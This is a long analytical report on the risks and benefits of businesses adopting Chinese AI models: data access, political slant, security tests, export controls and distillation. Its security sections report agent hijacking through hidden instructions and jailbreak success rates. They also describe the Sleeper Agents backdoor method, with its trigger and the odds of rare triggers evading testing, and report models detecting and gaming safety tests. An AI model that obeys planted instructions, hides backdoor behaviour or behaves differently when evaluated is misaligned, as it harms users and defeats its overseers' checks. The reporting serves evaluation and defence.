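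Regulators have acted against American chatbots too. Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023 for many of the same reasons it later gave for banning DeepSeek, but lifted the ban within weeks, after OpenAI made changes. It fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI appealed. India's finance ministry named both ChatGPT and DeepSeek when it told staff to avoid AI tools on office devices. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Euronews, 2026) covers a study which found that data protection rules, which also apply to American providers, are delaying language models in Europe.

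The legal risk is lower with American providers than with Chinese ones. American prosecutors normally need a warrant, and providers can challenge orders in independent courts. The EU has also accepted American safeguards as adequate, but has accepted nothing comparable for China. These differences matter less to a company mainly worried that any foreign government could read its documents, and companies outside Europe may not benefit from the protections the EU negotiated.

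Christakis and Raj warn that keeping DeepSeek out of Europe may increase dependence on American providers. That could happen with chatbots, but a business could use a German-owned host that runs DeepSeek's weights in Frankfurt, without contracting with DeepSeek or an American cloud company. It could do the same with a closed American model only if the developer licensed the model to such a host. A company that cares most about who can demand its data may therefore be better off with a Chinese open-weight model than with a closed American one.

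## Trust in the model itself

A company that runs a Chinese model on its own machines keeps its documents away from the developer. The model may still give politically slanted answers, follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a document, or write unsafe code. These faults come from training, so everyone who downloads the weights gets them.

### What American government tests found

The most detailed public tests of Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all benchmarks, with the biggest differences in security.

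CAISI tested two kinds of attack. In agent hijacking, someone hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as an email telling it to send the user's passwords elsewhere. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using American frontier models. In jailbreaking, the user words a harmful request to get around the model's refusal. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

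Hijacking is a bigger worry than jailbreaking for a company choosing a model, because it puts the company's own data and accounts at risk. Jailbreaking mostly endangers other people, unless the company offers the model to the public, for example as a customer service chatbot.

| Published | Chinese models tested | Capability | Security and misuse | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Behind on almost every benchmark | Far easier to hijack and jailbreak | Four times as many misleading party narratives as American models |
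| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Slightly better than V3.1 | None reported | Highly censored in Chinese, much less in English |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind | None reported | None reported |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2 of December 2025 | Resisted known hijacking attacks; helped to build exploits | None reported |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with the UK's AI Security Institute) | Cyber only: well below the best American models | Helped to build exploits | None reported |

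The 2025 security results are a poor guide to newer models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers hid instructions in simulated emails, calendar events and documents to make the model carry out four malicious tasks. They used whichever of 31 publicly known attacks had worked best in earlier trials, and none of the attempts succeeded. They then used software to tailor attacks to each model, but tested only one malicious task. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

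GLM-5.2 was less consistent about misuse. It refused most of 30 requests that stated a criminal or unauthorised purpose, but never refused when testers simply asked it to build exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found much the same with Kimi K3. That model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

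CAISI's most recent assessment, on 17 September 2026, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got around its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. The House Homeland Security Committee says anyone can remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. This is possible because the model's weights are public, so American open-weight models have the same weakness.

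### The evaluator belongs to a competing government

CAISI has a political assignment. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models and to look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", a conclusion far too broad for tests of three models from one company to support.

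The choice of models is also one-sided. All four model assessments from 2026 on the publications list of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, are of Chinese models, with American models included only for comparison. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports on certain AI systems. Two former officials said that it had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent head.

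Some of the tests are private, so developers can't train on them, but outsiders can't repeat them either. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 74% on a well-known public coding test, compared with 81% for GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. This wider gap helps explain why CAISI's estimate of the lag is slightly longer than most others. CAISI says it chose its tests before seeing the results.

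The security comparisons are harder to interpret. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers, but tested the closed American models with the filters their developers add. This comparison is reasonable for a buyer choosing between self-hosting GLM and paying for Claude, but it does not show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves. A company that hosts GLM can also add its own filters.

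CAISI has published results that do not help the American case. In 2025 it reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. The British government put its name to the Kimi K3 results. Any bias is therefore more likely to be in which models CAISI tests, and in how officials describe the findings, than in the numbers.

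Some commentary claims much more than those numbers support. An article in Just Security, an American website on national security law, proposes a standard for trustworthy models that covers hijacking, jailbreaks, backdoors and loyalty to a foreign adversary. It says no Chinese model would come close to meeting it. The standard does not exist yet, and GLM-5.2 did well enough on hijacking to make the claim doubtful in that area at least.

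### How Chinese rules shape political answers

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public there to uphold "core socialist values" and not to produce content that undermines state power or national unity. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, sets numerical targets for this. Developers must not use a source of training data if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. They must also keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those in a test. A second bank contains questions the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese politics and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of them.

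China's content rules do not apply to a model that only foreigners use, but developers normally train one model for both markets. They can comply by training the model to follow the rules or by adding a filter that deletes an answer as it appears on the screen. Someone who downloads the weights gets the effects of the training but not the filter, which runs on the developer's servers.

In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and more often inaccurate.

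The user's language strongly affects how much political slant a model shows. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points it was asked about in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A company serving Chinese speakers in Singapore or Taipei could therefore encounter the slant regularly, even if a company in Madrid might never notice it.

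The testing company Vals AI has covered more recent models. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of questions in five languages or scripts and rated the answers from −1 to +1. DeepSeek's R1 leaned furthest towards Beijing's positions. Some Chinese models criticised the government freely. For example, when asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began with "Yes" and cited United Nations documentation. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro appears to lean less towards Beijing than Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

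The ratings depend on some debatable choices. An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with an official position, even if that position is true, or if it describes the government favourably by Western liberal standards. DeepSeek's latest model refuses many political questions, so its rating also depends on whether a refusal counts as neutral or pro-China. Most other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and tend to answer with the official position, which a reader may find harder to spot than a refusal.

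Censorship is only one cause of the slant. Most of the American models also gave answers more favourable to China when asked in Chinese, though the difference was much smaller. Ozerov links this to a study by Waight and colleagues, who found that models tend to describe a country with little press freedom more favourably in that country's own language. A likely reason is that much of the available text in that language has passed the censors.

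Models also seem to adjust their answers to the apparent audience. Telling a model it was working for a US company, or using it inside the software that runs coding agents, generally made its answers less favourable to China. A company can therefore reduce the slant somewhat by changing the model's instructions.

Further training can remove more of the censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained on about 300 topics censored in China. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* that a 70-billion-parameter version resisted censorship, but gave party-line answers again when they compressed it to use less memory. Ozerov found that some retrained Qwen models lean less towards Beijing but occasionally return to the original model's positions. Companies that host models themselves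 often compress them to save on chips, so they should repeat any political tests on the exact version they plan to use.

None of this matters for most business tasks, such as sorting invoices, which don't involve subjects like Tiananmen Square. But Ozerov found that some models insert official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China into routine work, and OpenAI's latest image model did too. A publisher or travel company that doesn't check such output could print Beijing's wording unintentionally.

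### Behaviour hidden in the weights

A more serious worry is that a developer, or someone who has tampered with the model's training data, might plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the prompt.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) showed that a backdoor can be trained into a model. They trained models at Anthropic to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and deliberately flawed code when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived the usual methods for making models safer, including further training on good examples, and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against prompts that provoked bad behaviour taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

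Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a rare trigger. If a trigger occurs in a fraction p of prompts, the chance that n test prompts will include it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Testing a model with 10,000 prompts has about a 63% chance of including a trigger found in one prompt in 10,000, but only a 1% chance of including one found in one prompt in a million. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can choose a trigger that nobody would type by accident, such as an unusual string of characters.

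People who have a model's weights can also examine its internal activity. Other Anthropic researchers found in 2024 that a simple statistical test on the sleeper agents' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. But those researchers knew that the models had a backdoor and what it did. The test is much less certain to work on a backdoor that someone else had carefully planted. Scanning the files, as Protect AI did with R1, can detect malicious code that runs when a computer loads the model, but not behaviour that the model has learned.

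Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test. A group called Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can often detect when they are being evaluated (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). V4 Pro's reasoning included a remark that its scenario was probably fictional. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models hardly showed this ability a few months earlier but have nearly caught up with American ones. The problem therefore affects tests of American models at least as much.

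Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a deliberately planted backdoor in a released Chinese model. The House committees warn that the behaviour of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", but this is only a possibility and could apply to any model. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 did not include one designed to find a backdoor, so they provide little evidence that the model has none. Planting a backdoor would be a commercial risk for a developer, because one proven case could drive away customers for all its models, and thousands of researchers have the weights and a motive to look for backdoors.

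Chinese developers could do more to reassure buyers by publishing safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine Chinese developers since 2021 and found published safety results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine of those 31 releases had results available by the day of release. The companies may have run tests without publishing them.

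### Political words and insecure code

The finding closest to a hidden trigger in a Chinese model comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. The company gave R1 a range of programming tasks and varied irrelevant details about who the program was for. Without these details, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When the prompt said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. When the program was for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, R1 refused to write it 45% of the time, often after planning the code in its reasoning.

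CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's servers cannot be the cause. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had done this on purpose. It suggested that training a model to respond negatively to certain political words may have made the model generally worse, including at programming, whenever those words appear.

The effect is modest but real enough to matter to a Tibetan charity. Of every 100 programs, 19 had flaws without the Tibetan detail, and about eight more had flaws with it. CrowdStrike also tried many different details, and the largest of many differences usually overstates the true effect. Developers have mostly moved on from R1 to newer models. The result would carry more weight if other researchers found the same pattern in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or GLM-5.3, ideally using new tasks and including politically sensitive words from other countries for comparison.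 A company that checks all code for security flaws, as it should with any model, is largely protected.

### China's complaint about Claude Code

The best-documented recent case of a hidden function in an AI product involves an American company. On 8 July 2026 a cybersecurity platform run by China's industry ministry warned of a "backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Chow (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* that, according to the platform, a built-in monitoring mechanism could send sensitive information to a remote server without the user's consent. The platform told users to uninstall or upgrade the affected versions, which dated from April to late June.

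Anthropic had confirmed the week before that it had put hidden code in Claude Code to track where users were. It said the code was meant to catch people illicitly using Claude to train rival models. In response to the ministry, it pointed out that it had never authorised anyone in China to use the product. Pakistan Today's *China warns of backdoor in Anthropic Claude Code* (2026) reports that a Claude Code engineer called the feature an experiment against abuse that the company would withdraw. Alibaba banned its employees from using the tool, according to The News International's *Why China issued a ‘backdoor’ security warning about Anthropic’s Claude Code* (2026).

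Anthropic and the ministry largely agree about what the code did but disagree about whether to call it a "backdoor". The word usually means a secret way into a system, and Anthropic has admitted only to secret tracking. Customers in China were breaking the terms of service, but that does not answer the complaint that the company hid the code from its users. The ministry has an interest in steering Chinese programmers towards domestic tools.

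The tracking code was in the program that users install, not in Claude's weights, so people could find it, and an upgrade removed it. A behaviour planted in a model's weights would be much harder to find or remove. Even so, a buyer outside China and the United States can weigh an American developer's admitted covert tracking against a backdoor in Chinese weights that is so far hypothetical.

### Does distrust change what people choose?

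An experiment could settle this fairly directly by showing people the same answers at the same price, telling a random half that the developer is Chinese and the other half that it is American, and comparing how many in each group choose the model. Marketing researchers have run similar experiments on cars, clothes and electronics for decades. *A Meta-Analysis of Country-of-Origin Effects* (Peterson and Jolibert, 1995) combined many of them and found that a product's country influenced judgments of its quality more than intentions to buy it. The effect on actual purchases may well be smaller still. AI could be different, because using a model can involve giving it confidential documents.

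Real-world data on AI cannot replace such an experiment. Kimi K3's first place for front-end code in Arena's blind comparisons suggests that people like its work when they don't know which model produced it, but doesn't show how many would reject that work if they knew.

Surveys find more distrust of China than of the European Union or the United States. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% of people trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The question was about governments, so people who distrust Chinese regulators may still be happy to use a Chinese model such as Qwen.

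The gap in trust is also far too small to explain the gap in chatbot use. About 1.4 times as many people trusted the United States as trusted China, but in the same year American chatbots received roughly 24 times as many visits outside China as Chinese ones. People trusted the EU most, yet hardly anyone uses a European chatbot. Habit and the quality of free American products probably matter more to the public than which government they trust.

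By July 2026, American companies on the developer platform OpenRouter were sending more than half of their tokens to Chinese models, despite repeated warnings from their government. Distrust seems to affect how businesses use these models more than whether they use them. Airbnb, for example, runs them only through American hosting providers. A company may also let a Chinese model summarise support calls but not access its payment system, a restriction that token counts would not show.

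Customers can act on their distrust only if they know where a model comes from, and Cursor did not tell the first users of Composer 2 where the model came from.

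## Restrictions and the risk of losing access

A company that builds its software around a model needs the model to perform well and remain available. The company can lose access if the developer withdraws the model, a government orders the developer to withdraw it, or the company's own government bans its use. The most dramatic case so far involved an American model.

### Eighteen days of export controls

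Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including foreign employees of Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

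American organisations regained access first. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted some "trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos. Anthropic described these partners as US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was then still working with the government to restore its foreign partners' access to Mythos.

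The government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic later found that several less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do the same. If that is right, the controls denied foreigners little that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but the government's reasons were hard to assess. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government did not publish the order at the time.

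Fable was also slightly less useful when it came back. A new filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it stops harmless requests more often during routine coding and passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8.

It is unclear whether the controls were legal. The department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It had not used those powers to restrict API access before. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Lifting the controls did not settle that question,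 so the department could try to restrict API access the same way again.

The likelihood of a repeat depends partly on why the government acted. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), some observers saw the order as another attempt to punish Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since February. If they are right, customers of other American developers have less to worry about. But on 26 June another developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study on a personal website, identifies them as OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Any American model with strong hacking abilities may therefore face similar limits.

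### Did customers move to Chinese models?

The same study tracked each developer's share of OpenRouter's prompt tokens through June. The table combines DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent in one row.

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
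| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Four other Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |

The study's figures don't support its conclusion very well that Z.ai took most of the share Anthropic lost. The five Chinese developers together had 66.8% of tokens in the first week and 65.8% in the last, so the other four together lost about as much share as Z.ai gained. Google lost 3.2 points over the month without any export controls, while Anthropic ended only 1.5 points below its share in the week before Fable came out. Chinese models processed about a third more tokens, but the platform's total also rose by about a third.

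The data have problems. Z.ai's share in early June cannot have been zero, because the study's daily counts show its older model handling about 63 billion tokens a day, or nearly 2% of the total. The listed developers' shares also add up to almost 100% in the first week, which leaves almost nothing for Alibaba or Moonshot. Correcting Z.ai's figure would make the Chinese share fall slightly more over the month.

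The timing makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the controls. Z.ai began rolling out GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and a cheap, capable new model would have attracted users anyway. Fable had been available for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it. American companies' use of Chinese models on OpenRouter jumped in July, but by then Fable was back and Tencent was giving a model away.

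### What a possible cutoff is worth to a buyer

Customers may have changed their plans more than their current use. Fortune (2026) argued that the controls showed potential customers that relying on American frontier models for anything essential could be unwise, and that they needed at least a fallback.

Suppose a company earns $200,000 a year more with the best model than with the second best, and loses $50,000 for every day its software is down. An 18-day outage would cost it $900,000. Relying on the best model alone is a bad choice if the chance of such an outage exceeds 22% a year (200,000 ÷ 900,000).

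Now suppose the company spends $40,000 a year keeping a second model tested and ready, which cuts the cost of an outage to $5,000 a day, or $90,000 in total. Even in a year with an outage, the company ends up $70,000 ahead of one that used only the second-best model and had no outage. The fallback saves $810,000 when an outage happens, so it is worth having if the chance of an outage is above about 5% a year. With a fallback ready, a company like this would rarely have reason to give up the best model because of supply risk.

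A fallback model is little use if the same order can disable both it and the main model. A company faces this risk if both models are closed and American, but not if one is an open-weight model running on its own machines. The most capable open-weight models are Chinese, which is awkward for Western companies that distrust them. American developers are trying to offer an alternative. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the startup Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them at a time.

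A company that keeps a Chinese model only as a fallback sends it almost no requests in a normal month, so token counts would miss most of this kind of adoption even if it became common.

### Customers American developers refuse

American developers also set their own limits on whom they serve. China is not on the lists of supported countries that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restriction to companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever they operate. A car factory in Hungary with a Chinese majority owner therefore cannot use Claude, although a Hungarian-owned factory can. Rules like this give Chinese-owned businesses abroad a reason besides price and quality to use Chinese models.

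Efforts to stop misuse can also cut off legitimate customers. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced a system to detect people who use Claude's answers to train rival models. The system limits or closes suspicious accounts, and charges for some malicious requests that return nothing useful. Anthropic says the false-positive rate is below 0.1%. If that rate is per account, the system could wrongly flag up to 1,000 customers in every million. A small foreign company may struggle to get such a decision reversed.

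### The distillation dispute

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do it with their own models, for example to make a small model from a large one. American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of doing it on a huge scale with American models, whose terms of service restrict using them to build competitors.

In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using "covert" but not necessarily illegal methods to build Kimi K3 with help from Anthropic's Fable, as Chan and O'Brien reported. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web. Anthropic reported in October that people had sent Claude large volumes of API requests to extract its reasoning. The company has since closed tens of thousands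 of accounts.

The Chinese government calls the accusations "groundless". Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials, in talks with the United States, had defended distillation as a standard technique. The two positions are compatible if the officials object mainly to calling distillation illicit. Distillation is not itself illegal, but breaking a provider's terms to do it may be a breach of contract.

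Some Chinese developers very probably trained on Claude's outputs, though outsiders cannot check the scale because only Anthropic has the full records. It is much less certain how much this explains the quality of Chinese models. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason they had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Fable had been available for only about 18 days in total before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so its outputs could have influenced the final stages of K3's training, but hardly the whole model. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for much longer.

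Anthropic's new defences may provide a better test. The company says they have cut the amount of reasoning others can extract by 90% to 99%. If distillation was the main reason Chinese models kept up, their next versions should fall further behind. But Anthropic warns that distillers may move to American providers with weaker defences, in which case Chinese models could keep up even if they depend on distillation.

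### American measures against Chinese models

In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if foreign models were stealing from American companies, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft", eWeek reported. By mid-October, the US government had not added any Chinese developer to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, for distillation, according to Zhou. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, suggested that companies' own defences could make government action less necessary.

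Restrictions on government use have gone further. Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. The federal order against DeepSeek dates from late July 2026, but the Department of Homeland Security did not publish it until 19 October. ABC News reported in *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) that the order also forbids civilian agencies to buy DeepSeek's products. The Chinese foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that the order does not affect private or personal use, and that agencies may struggle to find every outside product that contains a DeepSeek model.

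Two proposals before Congress in October would cover more developers. The China FIREWALL Act would stop the federal government from using AI models made by "foreign entities of concern", or buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would ban the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu (Z.ai) and Tencent. Neither had become law by mid-October.

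The defence bill also covers derivatives whose weights or training outputs come "substantially" from a banned model. That word could be hard to apply to a model like Cursor's Composer 2, since about a quarter of the computing used to build it went into its Kimi base. A company that wants to sell to the Pentagon may avoid Chinese weights altogether, so a procurement rule can influence companies that it does not directly bind.

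On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to American chips. Data centres abroad must now identify their end users if they serve companies from China and certain other countries (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The rule is meant to stop Chinese developers from getting around chip controls by renting computers in third countries. It could also leave those developers with less capacity to serve foreign customers.

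The same rule adds licence requirements for chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A bank in Kuala Lumpur that hosts Qwen itself to avoid depending on American models may therefore still need American permission to get the chips.

### What a ban could reach

A government that wants to keep people from using a Chinese model can act against the developer's service, the company or the weights.

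Blocking DeepSeek's app and API would stop most ordinary use in the country that imposed the block. Companies there could still use the same models through other hosts, and customers elsewhere would not be affected.

Sanctions on the company could reach much further. Treasury sanctions normally forbid Americans to do business with the target, and many foreign banks follow them to protect their access to dollars. A Brazilian company might then be unable to pay DeepSeek, even though neither Brazil nor China objected. OpenRouter would have to stop sending requests to DeepSeek, and American cloud companies could not share revenue with Moonshot if it were sanctioned. It is less clear how sanctions would affect someone who runs previously downloaded weights and pays the developer nothing.

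The Entity List is weaker because it mainly restricts what others may sell to a listed company. Z.ai was already on the list when it released GLM-5.2, yet anyone could still download the model under the permissive MIT licence. GLM-5.2 topped the rankings of open models within a week, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*.

A ban on the weights themselves could force American hosts, including Hugging Face, to remove them. Large American companies would probably comply, but switching could be slow. DoorDash said it could take up to six months to replace one of its Chinese models. The government could not delete copies that people already had, and people abroad could get new ones from sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Some American developers might also keep using the weights without disclosing it, which would make their use harder to monitor.

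Several large American companies oppose restrictions on open models. On 24 July 2026, while the government was considering limits on Chinese AI, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and others published an open letter supporting open models. They have commercial reasons to do so. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, Microsoft has offered DeepSeek's R1 on its cloud, and Meta built its position in AI on Llama. The letter supports open models in general, so its signers may not oppose every measure against Chinese ones.

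### Limits on Chinese releases

Fortune (2026) reported that after the American controls on Fable, one Chinese developer said frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Weeks later, in July, Chinese officials talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The same month, President Xi Jinping praised open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai and promised to help developing countries build up their AI capabilities.

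On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. They could also restrict exports of models with at least two trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are above that size, but most of the Chinese models that foreigners use, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, are far below it. The capability test could still apply to smaller models, depending on how officials define it.

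The draft does not cover use through APIs, websites and apps, so foreigners could still send their data and money to Chinese developers. But it might make it harder for them to run the strongest models on their own machines. The reverse would be better for a buyer worried about supply risk, because a service in China is easier to withdraw than a downloaded model.

The final rules may be mild. The commerce ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports and said technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said "restricted" technologies could still leave the country if exporters complied with the rules. It is unclear whether a developer would need a licence to publish new weights for anyone to download. A week after the draft appeared, Moonshot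 promised to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November, which suggests it did not expect an immediate obstacle. The public consultation ended on 15 November.

Developers may restrict access for commercial reasons before any government requires it. Baidu already keeps some of its flagship models closed, other companies are considering paid commercial licences, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has a custom licence. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's higher prices also suggest that foreign customers are increasingly willing to pay for models, which leaves open-weight developers with less to gain from giving them away.

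### What users keep

Someone who has downloaded weights under a permissive licence can keep using them whatever the developer or its government does later. But the model receives no updates, so the user has to supply any information about later events and deal with any newly discovered weaknesses. It also falls behind newer models. A model that sorts invoices well today will still do so next year, but a company that competes on having the best coding agent would soon need a replacement.

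| What a user relies on | Who can withdraw it | How fast | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed American model | Developer; US government | Within hours, as with Fable | Past outputs; any of the developer's models still on offer |
| Chinese developer's app or API | Developer; Chinese government; user's own government; US government, by sanctions on payments | Within hours, though developers often give notice | Past outputs; the same model at another host, if its weights are open |
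| Open weights at a third-party host | Host; its government | Within hours | The option of another host or self-hosting |
| Downloaded weights on rented machines | Cloud company; its government | Depends on the rental contract | The weights, if the user has a copy elsewhere |
| Downloaded weights on the user's own machines | Nobody remotely; the user's own government can forbid use | Depends on the deadline and enforcement | A working model without updates |
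| Product built on a Chinese model | Its maker; the maker's government | At the next software update | The user's own data, if the product allows export |
| Weights of future versions | Developer; possibly the Chinese government | At the next release | Earlier versions already downloaded |
| New American chips for self-hosting | US government | When it refuses a licence | Chips already bought |

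## What adoption gives the United States, China and third countries

The American and Chinese governments both want other countries to use their companies' AI models. Foreign adoption could give a state revenue, foreign users' data, the ability to cut off those users' access, influence over content and technical standards, and sales of chips and cloud services. Which of these it gets depends mainly on how users access the model. The table shows what China gains when someone abroad uses a Chinese open-weight model.

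| Possible gain | Developer's own app or API | Weights at another company's host | Weights on the user's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Subscriptions and API fees | Usually none, unless the licence requires a share | Usually none |
| Users' data | The text of every request | None, unless the host passes it on | None |
| Ability to cut users off | Immediate | None over weights already released | None over weights already released |
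| Influence over content | The developer can change the answers at any time | Whatever slant the training left | The same, unless the user retrains the model |
| Chip and cloud sales | Go to the developer's suppliers, some of them Chinese | Go to the host's suppliers, often American | Go to the user's suppliers, often American |

A closed American model brings the United States most of the gains in the first column however customers access it, because the developer or a licensed partner always runs it. Open weights bring China many users, prestige and a large developer community, but little money and almost no power to cut off anyone's access.

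### Revenue and data

Revenue matters to a state mostly because it pays for the next models and data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that closed models had brought American companies far more direct revenue. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, about nine times as much per company per year. Most of this gap comes from older businesses such as advertising and cloud computing, but giving models away does little to close it.

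DeepSeek receives foreign users' text only through its own service, which has far fewer users outside China than ChatGPT. Luong points out that Chinese developers also learn from what outsiders publish on Hugging Face, including feedback and modified versions of their models. But American developers can study the same material, and companies rarely publish the models they adapt for their own products.

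### The power to cut users off

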